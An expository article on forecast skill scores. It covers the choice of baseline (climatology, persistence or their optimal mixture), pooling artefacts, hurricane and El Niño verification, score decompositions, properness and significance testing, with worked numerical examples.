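A single overall score can still give places very unequal weight. In slides on the same research, Hamill and Juras consider a dry day at two locations that both had a 5% forecast chance of heavy rain. The base rates were 5% at A and 25% at B, so the skill was 0 at A and 0.96 at B. Averaging the two skill scores gives 0.48, but adding up the errors before calculating skill gives 0.92, because the baseline's squared error is 25 times as large at B as at A.

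Rainfall forecasts can score much higher when places with different climates are pooled. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of US forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day. They used the equitable threat score, which counts correct forecasts of rain relative to misses and false alarms, after allowing for hits expected by chance. Pooling the whole country gave a score of 0.415. When they divided locations into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by group size, the result was about 0.28. Most individual locations scored well below 0.415, because the pooled score gave more weight to wet regions, where forecasts did better.

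When separate skill scores are averaged, a single small baseline error can dominate the result. At location A, a forecast of 10% on a dry day would have a squared error of 0.01 against the baseline's 0.0025, for a skill of −3. Averaging this with the 0.96 at B would give about −1, although both forecasts were nearly right. Evaluators therefore need enough data in each group to prevent this.

Another remedy is to define the event relative to the local climate, such as a day warmer than the local median. The base rate is then 50% everywhere, so pooling is less likely to create false skill. But this changes the event being forecast, and a farmer may need to know whether the temperature will fall below freezing, which is much more common in some places than in others.

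Hamill and Juras also recommend scoring a climatology forecast with the same procedure used for the real forecasts, to check that its skill is zero. On the two islands, a pooled evaluation would give it a skill of 0.64, so the evaluator would know that something was wrong before scoring any real model.

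## When persistence beats climatology, and the mixture that beats both

Whether persistence or climatology has the smaller error depends on how strongly the value of the series at the forecast horizon is correlated with its value today. If the statistical properties of the series do not change over time, a short calculation gives the exact correlation at which the two forecasts have equal error. It also gives a weighted average of the two that is more accurate than either.

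### A correlation of one half

Suppose a series is stationary, meaning its mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Let $r$ be its autocorrelation at the forecast horizon $h$, the correlation between values $h$ steps apart. Climatology always forecasts $\mu$, so its MSE is $\sigma^2$.

The persistence error is $y_T-y_{T+h}$. Subtracting the mean from both values changes nothing, so the error equals today's departure from the mean minus the later departure. The square of a difference is the sum of the two squares minus twice the product. Each square averages $\sigma^2$, and the product averages $r\sigma^2$, which gives

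$$E\big[(y_T-y_{T+h})^2\big]=\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2r\sigma^2=2\sigma^2(1-r).$$

Persistence has a smaller MSE than climatology, whose MSE is $\sigma^2$, only when the correlation $r$ between the starting value and the outcome is greater than 0.5. If the two values are unrelated, persistence has twice the MSE of climatology, because it adds the randomness of the starting value to the randomness of the outcome. With $r=0.4$, a high value today makes a high value later more likely, but repeating today's value still has an MSE 20% larger than forecasting the long-run mean.

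If a series has regular seasons, the calculation applies to its anomalies. The 0.5 threshold also holds for the MAE if the values follow a bell curve, because each forecast's MAE is then about 0.8 times its RMSE.

### Why a mixture does better

An unusually high value is often partly lasting and partly temporary. Persistence carries the whole departure forward and climatology drops it. A mixture can keep a share $w$ of it:

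$$\hat y_{T+h}=w\,y_T+(1-w)\,\mu.$$

Expanding the square as before gives the MSE of this forecast:

$$\sigma^2(1-2wr+w^2)=\sigma^2\big[(1-r^2)+(w-r)^2\big].$$

The weight affects only the last term, which is zero when $w=r$. The best mixture therefore puts weight $r$ on the last value and $1-r$ on the mean, and its MSE is $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$. If a reservoir normally stands at 50 metres, today's reading is 60 and the correlation at the horizon is 0.8, the forecast is 58.

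| Autocorrelation at the horizon | MSE of climatology | MSE of persistence | MSE of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00σ² | 0.40σ² | 0.36σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 0.2 | 1.00σ² | 1.60σ² | 0.96σ² |

The mixture improves most on the better of persistence and climatology when the two are equally good, which happens at a correlation of 0.5. Its MSE is then 25% lower than theirs, and its RMSE is 13% lower.

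Forecasters must estimate the weight from past data, and the precision they need depends on $r$. At a correlation of 0.5, any weight between 0 and 1 beats both simple forecasts. At 0.8, the weight must lie between 0.6 and 1 to beat persistence, so a poor estimate can easily erase the small gain over persistence.

### Crossover horizons

Autocorrelation usually fades as the lag grows, so persistence tends to be better at short horizons and climatology at long ones. The table shows a series whose autocorrelation at lag $h$ is $0.9^h$. For such a series, the mixture is the same as damped persistence.

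| Horizon (steps) | Autocorrelation | MSE of persistence | MSE of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20σ² | 0.19σ² |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.54σ² | 0.47σ² |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.94σ² | 0.72σ² |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.04σ² | 0.77σ² |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.76σ² | 0.99σ² |

Climatology has an MSE of $\sigma^2$ at every horizon, so it overtakes persistence between steps 6 and 7. The crossover depends strongly on how quickly the autocorrelation decays. With a one-step correlation of 0.8 it comes after about 3 steps, and with 0.99 after about 69.

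An evaluator who uses only one of the two baselines at every horizon will therefore credit skill to forecasts that have none. Forecasting the average would appear to remove 43% of the error at 20 steps when compared with persistence, and repeating the last value would appear to remove 80% at one step when compared with climatology.

Earlier work on river forecasts found, as expected, that persistence was the most suitable baseline at short lead times and climatology at longer ones. Tanguy, Harrigan and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Verification in Operational Hydrological Forecasting*, studied how the best baseline for the European Flood Awareness System, which predicts river flow from six hours to ten days ahead, varies with the characteristics of each river basin. We would expect this variation from the algebra, because a river that rises and falls slowly has a higher autocorrelation,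 and hence a later crossover, than one that responds to rain within hours.

### Murphy's proposal

The meteorologist Allan Murphy thought that a combination of climatology and persistence should have become the standard baseline for skill scores long ago. In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992), he starts from the principle, which he describes as generally agreed, that the baseline should be the most accurate naive method. Other meteorologists had worked out when climatology beats persistence more than 30 years earlier, and had shown at about the same time that a combination beats both. Murphy found that these results had had little if any effect on practice.

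He predicted that adopting the mixture would lower the published skill scores of many types of operational weather forecast. The drop can be large. At a horizon where the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with an MSE of $0.70\sigma^2$ has an MSE 30% lower than either simple baseline's but only 7% lower than the mixture's. For a forecast with an MSE of $0.10\sigma^2$, the reduction would fall only from 90% to 87%. Changing the baseline therefore lowers scores most for the least skilful forecasts, which may help explain why the idea was slow to spread.

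Solar forecasters adopted the mixture most explicitly. According to a news release from AIP Publishing (2019), their field lacked a unified verification procedure, which made forecasts difficult to compare. Dazhi Yang proposed the mixture as the common baseline. Yang's *Making reference solar forecasts* (2019) derives the relationship between the three forecasts and identifies the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon as the main guide to choosing among them. Yang's *Standard of reference* (2019) applies the method to day-ahead forecasts for 32 sites around the world over a year. A later review by Yang and many colleagues, *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*, "highly recommended" an RMSE skill score with the mixture as its baseline.

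A later test supports this recommendation, at least for squared error. Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, used measurements from four sites in the Pampa Húmeda region of South America to forecast the clear-sky index, the ratio of actual to clear-sky sunlight. On hourly data, the mixture had a clearly lower RMSE than persistence or climatology at every horizon, and it came close to a regression on the last five observations. Their curves use 2020 data both to set the weights and to score the forecasts, which favours any fitted method, but they report only slight changes when they took the weights from the previous year.

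On MAE, simple persistence of the clear-sky index was competitive up to about three hours ahead, although it did poorly on RMSE. This is probably because the index does not follow a bell curve. Clear hours tend to follow clear hours, so persistence is often almost exactly right but occasionally very wrong, and the large errors raise the RMSE more than the MAE. The weight $r$ minimises squared error, so the mixture may not be the hardest baseline to beat on MAE.

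Averaging the last few observations is another way to move from persistence towards climatology. In *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020), Marchesoni and Alonso-Suárez found that the best number of observations to average grows with the horizon. An average over a limited number of observations still does worse than climatology beyond a certain horizon.

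The older baselines remain in use. The review *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) lists persistence, persistence of the clear-sky index and climatology as separate reference forecasts. For day-ahead forecasts, its clear-sky version uses the index from 48 hours earlier. That version beats climatology on squared error only where cloudiness two days apart has a correlation above one half.

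### Hurricane tracks

Hurricane forecasters were using a baseline of this kind well before Murphy's article. CLIPER, short for "climatology and persistence", dates from 1972. It forecasts a storm's path from data such as its current position and motion, using statistical relationships estimated from past storms. The US National Hurricane Center now uses CLIPER5, which forecasts up to five days ahead. A companion model, Decay-SHIFOR5, forecasts wind speed, including the weakening of storms over land.

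In the Center's latest annual assessment, the *Forecast Verification Report* for the 2025 season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) treat these models' errors as the "no-skill" level and express skill as the percentage by which the official forecast improves on them.

| Atlantic forecasts, 2025 | Official error | Baseline error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 12 hours ahead | 20.1 nautical miles | 41.5 | 52% |
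| Track, 48 hours ahead | 53.4 nautical miles | 190.6 | 72% |
| Track, 120 hours ahead | 162.0 nautical miles | 438.5 | 63% |
| Wind speed, 48 hours ahead | 13.7 knots | 23.1 | 41% |

The baseline shows whether a season was hard to forecast. In the Atlantic, official errors in wind speed at 48 hours were 37% larger than the average for the previous five years, but the baseline's errors were 40% larger, so skill rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. In the eastern North Pacific, official track errors at 12 hours fell by 17% and the baseline's by 15%, so most of that improvement came from storms that were easier to forecast. At 120 hours, official errors fell by 26% and the baseline's by only 1%, which is much better evidence of progress.

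The CLIPER5 baseline can also be used to compare forecasting models with one another. For the Atlantic track forecasts that every model in the comparison made, the average of Google DeepMind's set of forecasts had an error of 41 nautical miles at 48 hours, compared with 49 for the official forecast and 191 for CLIPER5. At 120 hours, the main US global weather model had an error of 362 nautical miles, only 16% less than CLIPER5's 429, although the model simulates the whole atmosphere and CLIPER5 has no information about the atmosphere's current state.

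CLIPER5 can run on the storm positions that forecasters estimated at the time or on the corrected record that the Center compiles afterwards. Its errors are substantially lower with the corrected record. Cangialosi and colleagues use the real-time estimates, because the official forecasters had no access to the corrected record.

Critics have argued that CLIPER5 is a poor measure of how difficult storms are to forecast, and that an average of several forecasting models would be a better baseline. The Center replies with an unpublished study of 1990–2009, in which CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. This reply is convincing for one-day forecasts but weak for five-day ones. Cangialosi and colleagues themselves consider the baselines suitable for a whole season or longer but probably less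 useful for a single storm.

### The El Niño of 1997–98

A forecasting method that beats a weak baseline can still lose to a stronger one. In the 1990s, researchers usually judged El Niño forecasts against persistence of the current temperature anomaly. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, considered this test far too easy. In January 1988, sea temperatures in the eastern tropical Pacific were 0.75 degrees above normal, down from 2.03 degrees in September. Persistence would have forecast that they would stay 0.75 degrees above normal, but a strong La Niña developed within months. Even a forecast of a return to normal would have looked skilful by comparison.

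Their alternative, ENSO-CLIPER, also uses the recent trend. They fitted 480 equations, one for each combination of 12 starting months, five climate indices and eight lead times. Each equation could draw on 14 candidate predictors, such as the average temperature over the last one, three or five months and its recent change. They kept a predictor only if it was statistically significant and explained at least another 2.5% of the variance. When no predictor qualified, as happened at some longer leads, the forecast was climatology.

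Separate equations for each month make sense because temperatures in the tropical Pacific persist more strongly in some seasons than in others. In the central region that forecasters watch most closely, persistence at the shortest lead explained 92% of the variance in forecasts for November to January (a correlation of about 0.96), but only 45% in forecasts for May to July (about 0.67). At leads of a year or more, the equations typically gave the starting temperature a negative weight, since El Niño tends to be followed by La Niña.

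After correcting for the inflated skill that comes from fitting to past data, Knaff and Landsea expected ENSO-CLIPER to explain up to 41% of the variance nine to eleven months ahead, compared with at most 17% for persistence. At the shortest lead both reached 92%, so the extra predictors mattered only at longer leads.

The very strong El Niño of 1997–98 then provided a real-time test. Landsea and Knaff (2000), in *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting*, compared 12 models with ENSO-CLIPER over seven successive seasons. At leads of up to eight months, none had a lower RMSE than ENSO-CLIPER. Six to eight months ahead, a physics-based model from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction had an error of 1.11 degrees, which was 46% lower than the 2.06 of persistence, the traditional standard, but slightly higher than ENSO-CLIPER's 1.06.

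At leads of nine to fourteen months, two statistical methods beat ENSO-CLIPER by more than 5%, and no physics-based model did. No method, including ENSO-CLIPER, forecast even half of the peak warming at leads of six to eleven months. Some models did better on part of the event. The US model's forecasts of its onset, two seasons ahead, had an error 31% below the baseline's, but that figure comes from two forecasts. The whole comparison rests on seven forecasts of a single event at each lead, which Landsea and Knaff say is too few for meaningful significance tests. The result is good evidence that using persistence as the baseline had exaggerated forecast skill, but weak evidence about which of the 1990s models was best.

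Weather services nevertheless anticipated this El Niño's effects on winter weather half a year ahead. Once an El Niño is under way, it tends to last into the northern winter and peak then, so a forecast can be useful to the public without being more skilful than a simple statistical rule.

### Predicting the benchmark scores of language models

The comparison between the latest value and the average also arises when researchers use old test results to predict how well an AI model will do on new questions. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tried this with results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a coding test that keeps adding new problems. The data covered 1,055 problems released between May 2023 and April 2025. For each month, they forecast the share of problems each model would solve from its scores on earlier months.

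The climatology baseline, the average of all earlier months, had an MAE of 0.155. Persistence, which repeats the previous month's score, had an MAE of 0.085, or 45.1% lower. One possible explanation is that models had seen some of the older problems in training, which would inflate the average. When the researchers used only months after each model's training data ended, persistence still reduced the error by 39.0%. The forecasts covered only about a dozen target months, and all models faced the same problems in each, so the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. Leaving out any one month kept the full-data reduction between 41.5% and 49.3%.

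LiveCodeBench is an extreme case. On ten other benchmarks with monthly results, persistence had a 20% lower MAE than the historical mean. Simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which older months count progressively less, had a 37% lower MAE. Like the mixture, it gives recent data more weight without discarding the rest. A single month's score is noisy, and smoothing averages out some of the noise. With yearly scores, which draw on more questions, persistence was slightly better than smoothing.

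The mixture formula does not apply directly to these scores, because it assumes a fixed long-run mean. If new problems keep getting harder for a given model, the formula pulls forecasts toward an outdated average. On LiveCodeBench, persistence also beat smoothing, with an MAE of 0.085 against 0.091.

### Is a fitted mixture still a baseline?

Persistence requires no fitting, but the mixture requires estimates of the mean and the correlation. Knaff and Landsea searched through 14 predictors to build theirs. One could object that such a baseline is already a forecasting model, so calling it "no skill" is arbitrary.

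The line between a simple baseline and a forecasting method is not always clear. The South American solar study treated the mixture as a baseline and the regression on five past values as a forecasting method, yet the two performed almost equally well. Landsea and Knaff acknowledge that one could see ENSO-CLIPER as more than climatology and persistence, because its equations can use conditions in one part of the Pacific to predict changes in another. According to the Hurricane Center's report, setting up CLIPER properly takes some expertise.

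But the objection also applies to the simpler baselines. Climatology is the mixture with a weight of 0 on the last value, and persistence is the mixture with a weight of 1. Using persistence is therefore also a modelling decision, because it assumes a correlation of 1, which is less accurate than estimating the correlation from a reasonable amount of data. Climatology also requires estimating an average and choosing which years to include.

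A baseline tests the value of the information it leaves out. CLIPER5 does not use the day's winds and pressures, so a weather model that cannot beat it has gained nothing from simulating them. *How do I know if my forecasts are better?* (Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues, 2015) compared 23 baselines for the European flood system. The hardest to beat overall assumed that the latest observed rainfall and temperature would continue, and fed them into the system's full hydrological model. The hydrological model makes this more than a naive forecast, but the baseline isolates the contribution of the weather forecast, which is the only part that differs. It also had an advantage, because most of the "observed" flows in the comparison came from running the same hydrological model on observed weather.

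The size of a skill score depends on the method used to build the baseline, which is somewhat arbitrary and can change. The National Hurricane Center refitted CLIPER5 to newer data in 2005 and added the weakening of storms over land to its wind-speed baseline in 2006. On average, the second change lowers the baseline's errors in the Atlantic by 5% to 15% at horizons of up to three days. If it lowered the 48-hour error by 10% in 2025, the same official wind-speed forecasts would have had a skill of about 47% against the older baseline, instead of 41%.

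## How a skill score is built and what its value means

A skill score measures how far a forecast has moved from the baseline towards perfection. If $A_f$ is the forecast's score on some accuracy measure, $A_r$ the baseline's score and $A_p$ the score of a perfect forecast, then

$$SS=\frac{A_f-A_r}{A_p-A_r}.$$

For error measures such as the MAE, a perfect forecast scores zero and the formula becomes

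$$SS=1-\frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}.$$

The longer version of the formula is needed when higher scores are better. *Verification of climate forecasts*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of rainfall forecasts for 15 places in southern Brazil. The forecasts all name "above normal" as the most likely of three categories, and 12 are right. Random guessing would get five right on average, so the skill is (12 − 5)/(15 − 5), or 0.70.

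For the quarterly sales series, the candidate method has an MAE of 4 and an MSE of 16.

| Baseline | Baseline MAE | Skill on MAE | Baseline MSE | Skill on MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 7.5 | 0.47 | 80.5 | 0.80 |
| Last value | 6.5 | 0.38 | 64.5 | 0.75 |
| Quarterly means | 5.0 | 0.20 | 25.5 | 0.37 |
| Seasonal naive | 3.0 | −0.33 | 9.5 | −0.68 |

The four forecasts are the same in every row, so readers can't interpret a skill score without knowing the baseline. The score also depends on the error measure, because squaring exaggerates both gains and losses relative to the baseline. For example, a method whose RMSE is 10% below the baseline's has a skill of 0.10 on RMSE but 0.19 on MSE.

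A score of 1 means no error, and 0 means the same error as the baseline. The score has no lower limit, because a forecast's error can be arbitrarily large. The scale is also asymmetric, since halving the baseline's error gives 0.5 and doubling it gives −1. For the same reason, the candidate's skill against seasonal naive is −0.33, while seasonal naive's skill against the candidate is 0.25.

### Skill scores for probability forecasts

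The same formula turns any score for probability forecasts into a skill score. If an event happens on 10% of days, always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who averages 0.06 has a Brier skill score of 0.33.

The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to ordered categories by comparing cumulative probabilities with the outcome. In an example from *Verification of climate forecasts*, a forecaster gives below-normal, near-normal and above-normal rainfall probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, and rainfall turns out near normal. The forecast probability is 0.2 for below-normal rainfall and 0.6 for below-normal or near-normal rainfall, and the corresponding observed values are 0 and 1. The squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Climatology, which gives each category a probability of one third, scores 0.222, so the ranked probability skill score is 1 − 0.20/0.222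 = 0.10.

For a single forecast of this kind, a forecaster who is certain of above-normal rainfall scores 1 if rainfall is above normal and −2.60 if it is below normal.

The CRPS skill score does the same for quantities. In the sales series, a climatology that treats the three past values for each quarter as equally likely has an average CRPS of 4.11. The candidate gives single numbers, so its CRPS equals its MAE of 4, and its skill is 0.03. Its skill was 0.20 against a baseline that forecast only the quarterly means. The skill is lower here because the baseline scores better when its forecast includes uncertainty.

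### Correlation, spread and bias

A skill score does not show why a forecast did well or badly. For squared error, Murphy (1988) showed how to split it into parts. The baseline here is the mean of the outcomes being scored, so the skill score is the same as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Let $r$ be the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ their standard deviations, and $\bar f$ and $\bar o$ their means. The MSE is then

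$$(\bar f-\bar o)^2+\sigma_f^2+\sigma_o^2-2r\sigma_f\sigma_o.$$

The baseline's MSE is $\sigma_o^2$. Dividing by it, subtracting from 1 and completing the square gives

$$SS=r^2-\left(r-\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_o}\right)^2-\left(\frac{\bar f-\bar o}{\sigma_o}\right)^2.$$

The first term, the squared correlation, is the highest skill score the forecast could have. The second term, which Murphy called conditional bias, lowers the score when forecasts vary too much or too little for their correlation. The last term lowers it when forecasts are too high or too low on average.

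The candidate's forecasts are exactly 4 below sales in every quarter, so their correlation with sales is 1 and they have the same standard deviation as sales, 7.45. The only penalty is for bias, which is (4/7.45)², or 0.29, so the skill is 0.71. If every forecast were 8 too low, the correlation would still be 1, but the penalty would be 1.15 and the skill −0.15, which is worse than forecasting average sales every quarter.

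| Correlation | Forecast spread / observed spread | Bias / observed spread | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.40 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.20 |

Two forecasts in the table have a skill of 0.64 for different reasons. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, warn that this makes comparisons between models ambiguous. The reason also affects how a forecast can be improved, because a forecaster can estimate a constant bias from past errors and subtract it, but needs better information to raise the correlation. The example in climpred's documentation of this score removes the bias before calculating skill, which gives a higher skill than the raw forecasts would have.

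The last row corresponds to persistence forecasts for a stationary series with a correlation of 0.4 at the forecast horizon. These forecasts are unbiased and vary as much as the outcomes, so here their spread penalty exceeds their squared correlation. The mixture of persistence and climatology avoids that penalty by shrinking each forecast's departure from the mean.

Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, applied the split to a small sample of forecasts from a weather model, one to ten days ahead. After about four days, the model's skill was considerably lower than the maximum set by its squared correlation with the observed anomalies. The main cause was conditional bias, which arose because the model kept forecasting distinct weather features at lead times too long to predict them.

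Because the score penalises spread, skill at a given correlation is highest when the standard deviation of the forecasts is only $r$ times that of the outcomes, as Antonio (2026) shows for rainfall maps in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, where it forecast rain and where the rain fell, while a smooth forecast of light rain everywhere is penalised less. Gupta and colleagues fitted a model of the river Pitten in Austria by maximising the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. The simulated flow had a correlation of 0.86 with the observed flow, but rose by only 0.77 cubic metres per second for each extra cubic metre per second observed, so the model tended to underestimate floods.

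They proposed a replacement, now known as the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which measures how far the correlation between forecasts and observations, the ratio of their spreads and the ratio of their means are from 1. Unlike the earlier score, it doesn't reward forecasts that vary too little. But it has no baseline, and zero has no special meaning on its scale. A constant forecast of the mean gets about −0.41 if its undefined correlation is counted as zero. Someone who needs realistic peaks has reason to prefer this score, but someone who wants the best single guess of tomorrow's flow has little, because shrinking uncertain forecasts towards the mean lowers their squared error.

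Evaluators can also split skill measured against other baselines. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) compares a machine-learning weather model for Switzerland with a conventional model and separates the effect of bias from that of random error. A bias contribution near zero means only that the two models are about equally biased in that place, so both may still be badly biased.

Probability forecasts have a similar split. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) sets out the version that Murphy gave for the Brier score in 1973:

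$$\text{Brier score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on half of all days and 20% on the rest, and it rains on 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Always forecasting the 50% base rate would give a Brier score of 0.25, the uncertainty component. The forecaster can tell wetter days from drier ones, and this discrimination lowers the score by 0.01. But the stated probabilities are 20 percentage points off, which raises it by 0.04. The Brier score is therefore 0.28 and the skill is −0.12. Forecasts of 60% and 40% would have had a skill of 0.04. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) adds methods for judging how much of each component could be due to sampling error, which matters when discrimination is this weak.

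### Average the errors before dividing

In the sales series, the absolute errors of persistence are 7, 2, 14 and 3, and the candidate's are all 4. Calculating skill for each quarter gives 0.43, −1, 0.71 and −0.33, which average −0.05. Calculating it from the two MAEs gives 0.38. The quarter with a persistence error of only 2 dominates the average, as the small baseline error did in the rainfall example.

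The two calculations can also give similar results. *Verification of climate forecasts* has an example with 15 stations in Kenya, where the ratio of average errors gives a skill of about 0.32 and the average of the station scores is about 0.28.

The ratio of average errors has its own weighting, however. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, showed that the overall skill is a weighted average of the skill in each subset, with weights

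$$\frac{N_i}{N}\times\frac{\text{baseline error in subset } i}{\text{baseline error overall}},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of forecasts in the subset. In one of their invented examples, two 30-year periods have skills of 0.15 and 0.08, but the overall skill is 0.09, since the baseline's errors are much larger in the second period. Raising the skill in the first period to 0.58 lifts the overall figure only to 0.13. Raising it in the second to 0.54 lifts the overall figure to 0.51.

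This weighting is reasonable if larger errors do more harm, because the overall skill then reflects the total harm that the forecasts avoid. But overall skill is a poor guide to whether a method works in most situations, so an evaluator should also report the skill for each subset. Pooling places with different climates can also create false skill, as in the example of the two islands.

### When the baseline depends on the outcomes

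A proper score gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, but a skill score made from it can give them one. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that this depends on the source of the baseline. If the evaluator takes the base rate from earlier data, the baseline's Brier score is a fixed number, and dividing by it doesn't change the forecasters' incentives. If the evaluator uses the frequency in the test period, the baseline's score varies with the outcomes, and the skill score is proper only in the limit of a very large sample. They correct a 2004 article in which Mason claimed that this skill score was proper.

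Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 10% on each of 30 independent days and will announce the same probability every day. If it rains on two days, the baseline's Brier score is 0.062, and if it rains on five, it is 0.139. Dividing by the smaller number magnifies errors in dry months. The forecaster therefore gains by shading the forecast towards what would suit a dry month, and the best probability to announce is about 8%. (This leaves out months with no rain at all, when the baseline has no error and the skill score is undefined.)

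This dishonesty raises expected skill by only about 0.005, and over 300 days the best probability to announce is about 9.7%. The problem matters for small samples and rare events, and evaluators can avoid it by fixing the base rate in advance or by ranking forecasters on raw Brier scores.

The CAWCR page describes the ranked probability skill score as strictly proper but the Brier skill score as not strictly proper, although it allows the same two kinds of climatology as the baseline for both. The two scores are identical when there are two categories, so neither can be strictly proper.

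### Equal skill scores, unequal information

A skill score of 0.25 on MAE means that the forecasts are, on average, 25% closer to the outcomes than the baseline's. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that skill scores for probability forecasts often have no such simple meaning and can mislead.

One of Wheatcroft's examples is the ignorance score, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the information gained, in bits. Suppose a baseline gives the outcome a probability of 1/2 and a forecaster gives it 0.71. Their scores are 1 bit and 0.5 bits, so the skill is 0.5. If a second forecaster gives 1/4 to an outcome that the baseline gives 1/16, the scores are 2 bits and 4 bits, and the skill is again 0.5. But the first forecaster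 has raised the probability of the outcome by a factor of 1.4 and the second by a factor of 4.

A skill score of 1 may also be unattainable. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% on half of all days and 70% on the other half. A forecaster who knows the exact chance each day has an expected Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for the base rate, which gives a skill score of 0.16. Nobody could do better without further information, though a reader might think that 84% of the possible improvement remained. Wheatcroft would prefer to divide a forecast's gain over the baseline by the gain that the best possible probability forecast would achieve, but concedes that in practice nobody knows the latter.

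Ratios are also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft takes two methods with independent, normally distributed errors of the same average size and shows that over $N$ forecasts the expected MSE skill of one against the other is

$$1-\frac{N}{N-2}.$$

With ten forecasts, the expected skill score is −0.25 whichever method serves as the baseline, so each method tends to look worse than the other even though they are equally accurate. With 100 forecasts, the bias is −0.02. Errors of real methods tend to be correlated, because a surprising outcome makes all their errors larger, and this should make the bias smaller than in the example.

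Wheatcroft's remedy is to report the difference between the raw scores, which is unbiased and keeps their units. This works well when two methods forecast the same thing, but it doesn't help compare forecasts of hurricane tracks with forecasts of wind speed, or a calm season with an active one, which is the purpose of skill scores. Publishing the method's error beside the baseline's takes only one extra column and lets readers calculate either the difference or the skill score.

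### Skill at different horizons

Skill can rise at longer horizons even as forecasts get worse. In the Atlantic hurricane forecasts for 2025, the official track error grew less than threefold between 12 and 48 hours, while the baseline's error grew more than fourfold, so the skill rose from 52% to 72%.

When persistence is the baseline for a random walk, a method's skill can rise sharply with the horizon even if its error stays the same. The RMSE of persistence grows with the square root of the horizon, so a method whose RMSE stayed at the one-step RMSE of persistence would have an RMSE skill of 0 at one step, 0.5 at four steps and 0.9 at a hundred.

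Combining horizons into a single skill score hides this and gives the longest horizons the most influence. If the hurricane forecast errors at 12, 48 and 120 hours were averaged equally, the 12-hour forecasts would carry only 6% of the weight in the combined score because their baseline error is small. Reporting a separate score for each horizon, alongside the errors, avoids both problems.

### Could the gain be chance?

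If a method has an MAE of 4 over ten one-step forecasts and the baseline has an MAE of 5, the skill is 1 − 4/5 = 0.20, but a couple of lucky forecasts could produce that score. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1994) introduced the test that most economists now use to check whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

For each date $t$, the evaluator subtracts the baseline's loss (its absolute or squared error, say) from the method's loss to get a difference $d_t$. If the two are equally accurate, the differences average zero in the long run. The test statistic is the average difference divided by an estimate of its standard error:

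$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $h$ the horizon, $\hat\gamma_0$ the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ their covariance with the differences $k$ dates earlier. A negative value favours the method. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, values beyond about ±2 would occur 5% of the time in large samples. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the statistic as essentially a robust t-statistic.

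Suppose the ten differences in the example are −3, 1, −2, −4, 2, −1, −3, 0, −2 and 2. They average −1, with a variance of 4.2, so the standard error is 0.65 and the statistic is −1.54. An average difference of this size could easily be due to chance. If the same pattern held over 40 forecasts, the skill would still be 0.20 but the statistic would be −3.09, which is strong evidence of a real gain.

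The formula includes covariances because forecasts several steps ahead overlap. Two forecasts of sales a year ahead, issued in successive months, share eleven months of surprises, so their errors are alike and provide less evidence than two independent errors would. Estimating the covariances takes a lot of data. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that in small samples the expression under the square root is often negative for forecasts several steps ahead. The statistic then can't be calculated, and the evaluator needs another estimator of the variance.

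Even when it does exist, the test finds gains too easily in small samples. A common correction from 1997 multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with Student's t distribution. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a comparison of models for Canadian unemployment and inflation, applies it at horizons of up to twelve months. With 30 forecasts at that horizon, the multiplier is 0.62, so a statistic of 3 becomes 1.85 and is no longer significant. With one-step forecasts and a large sample, the correction hardly matters.

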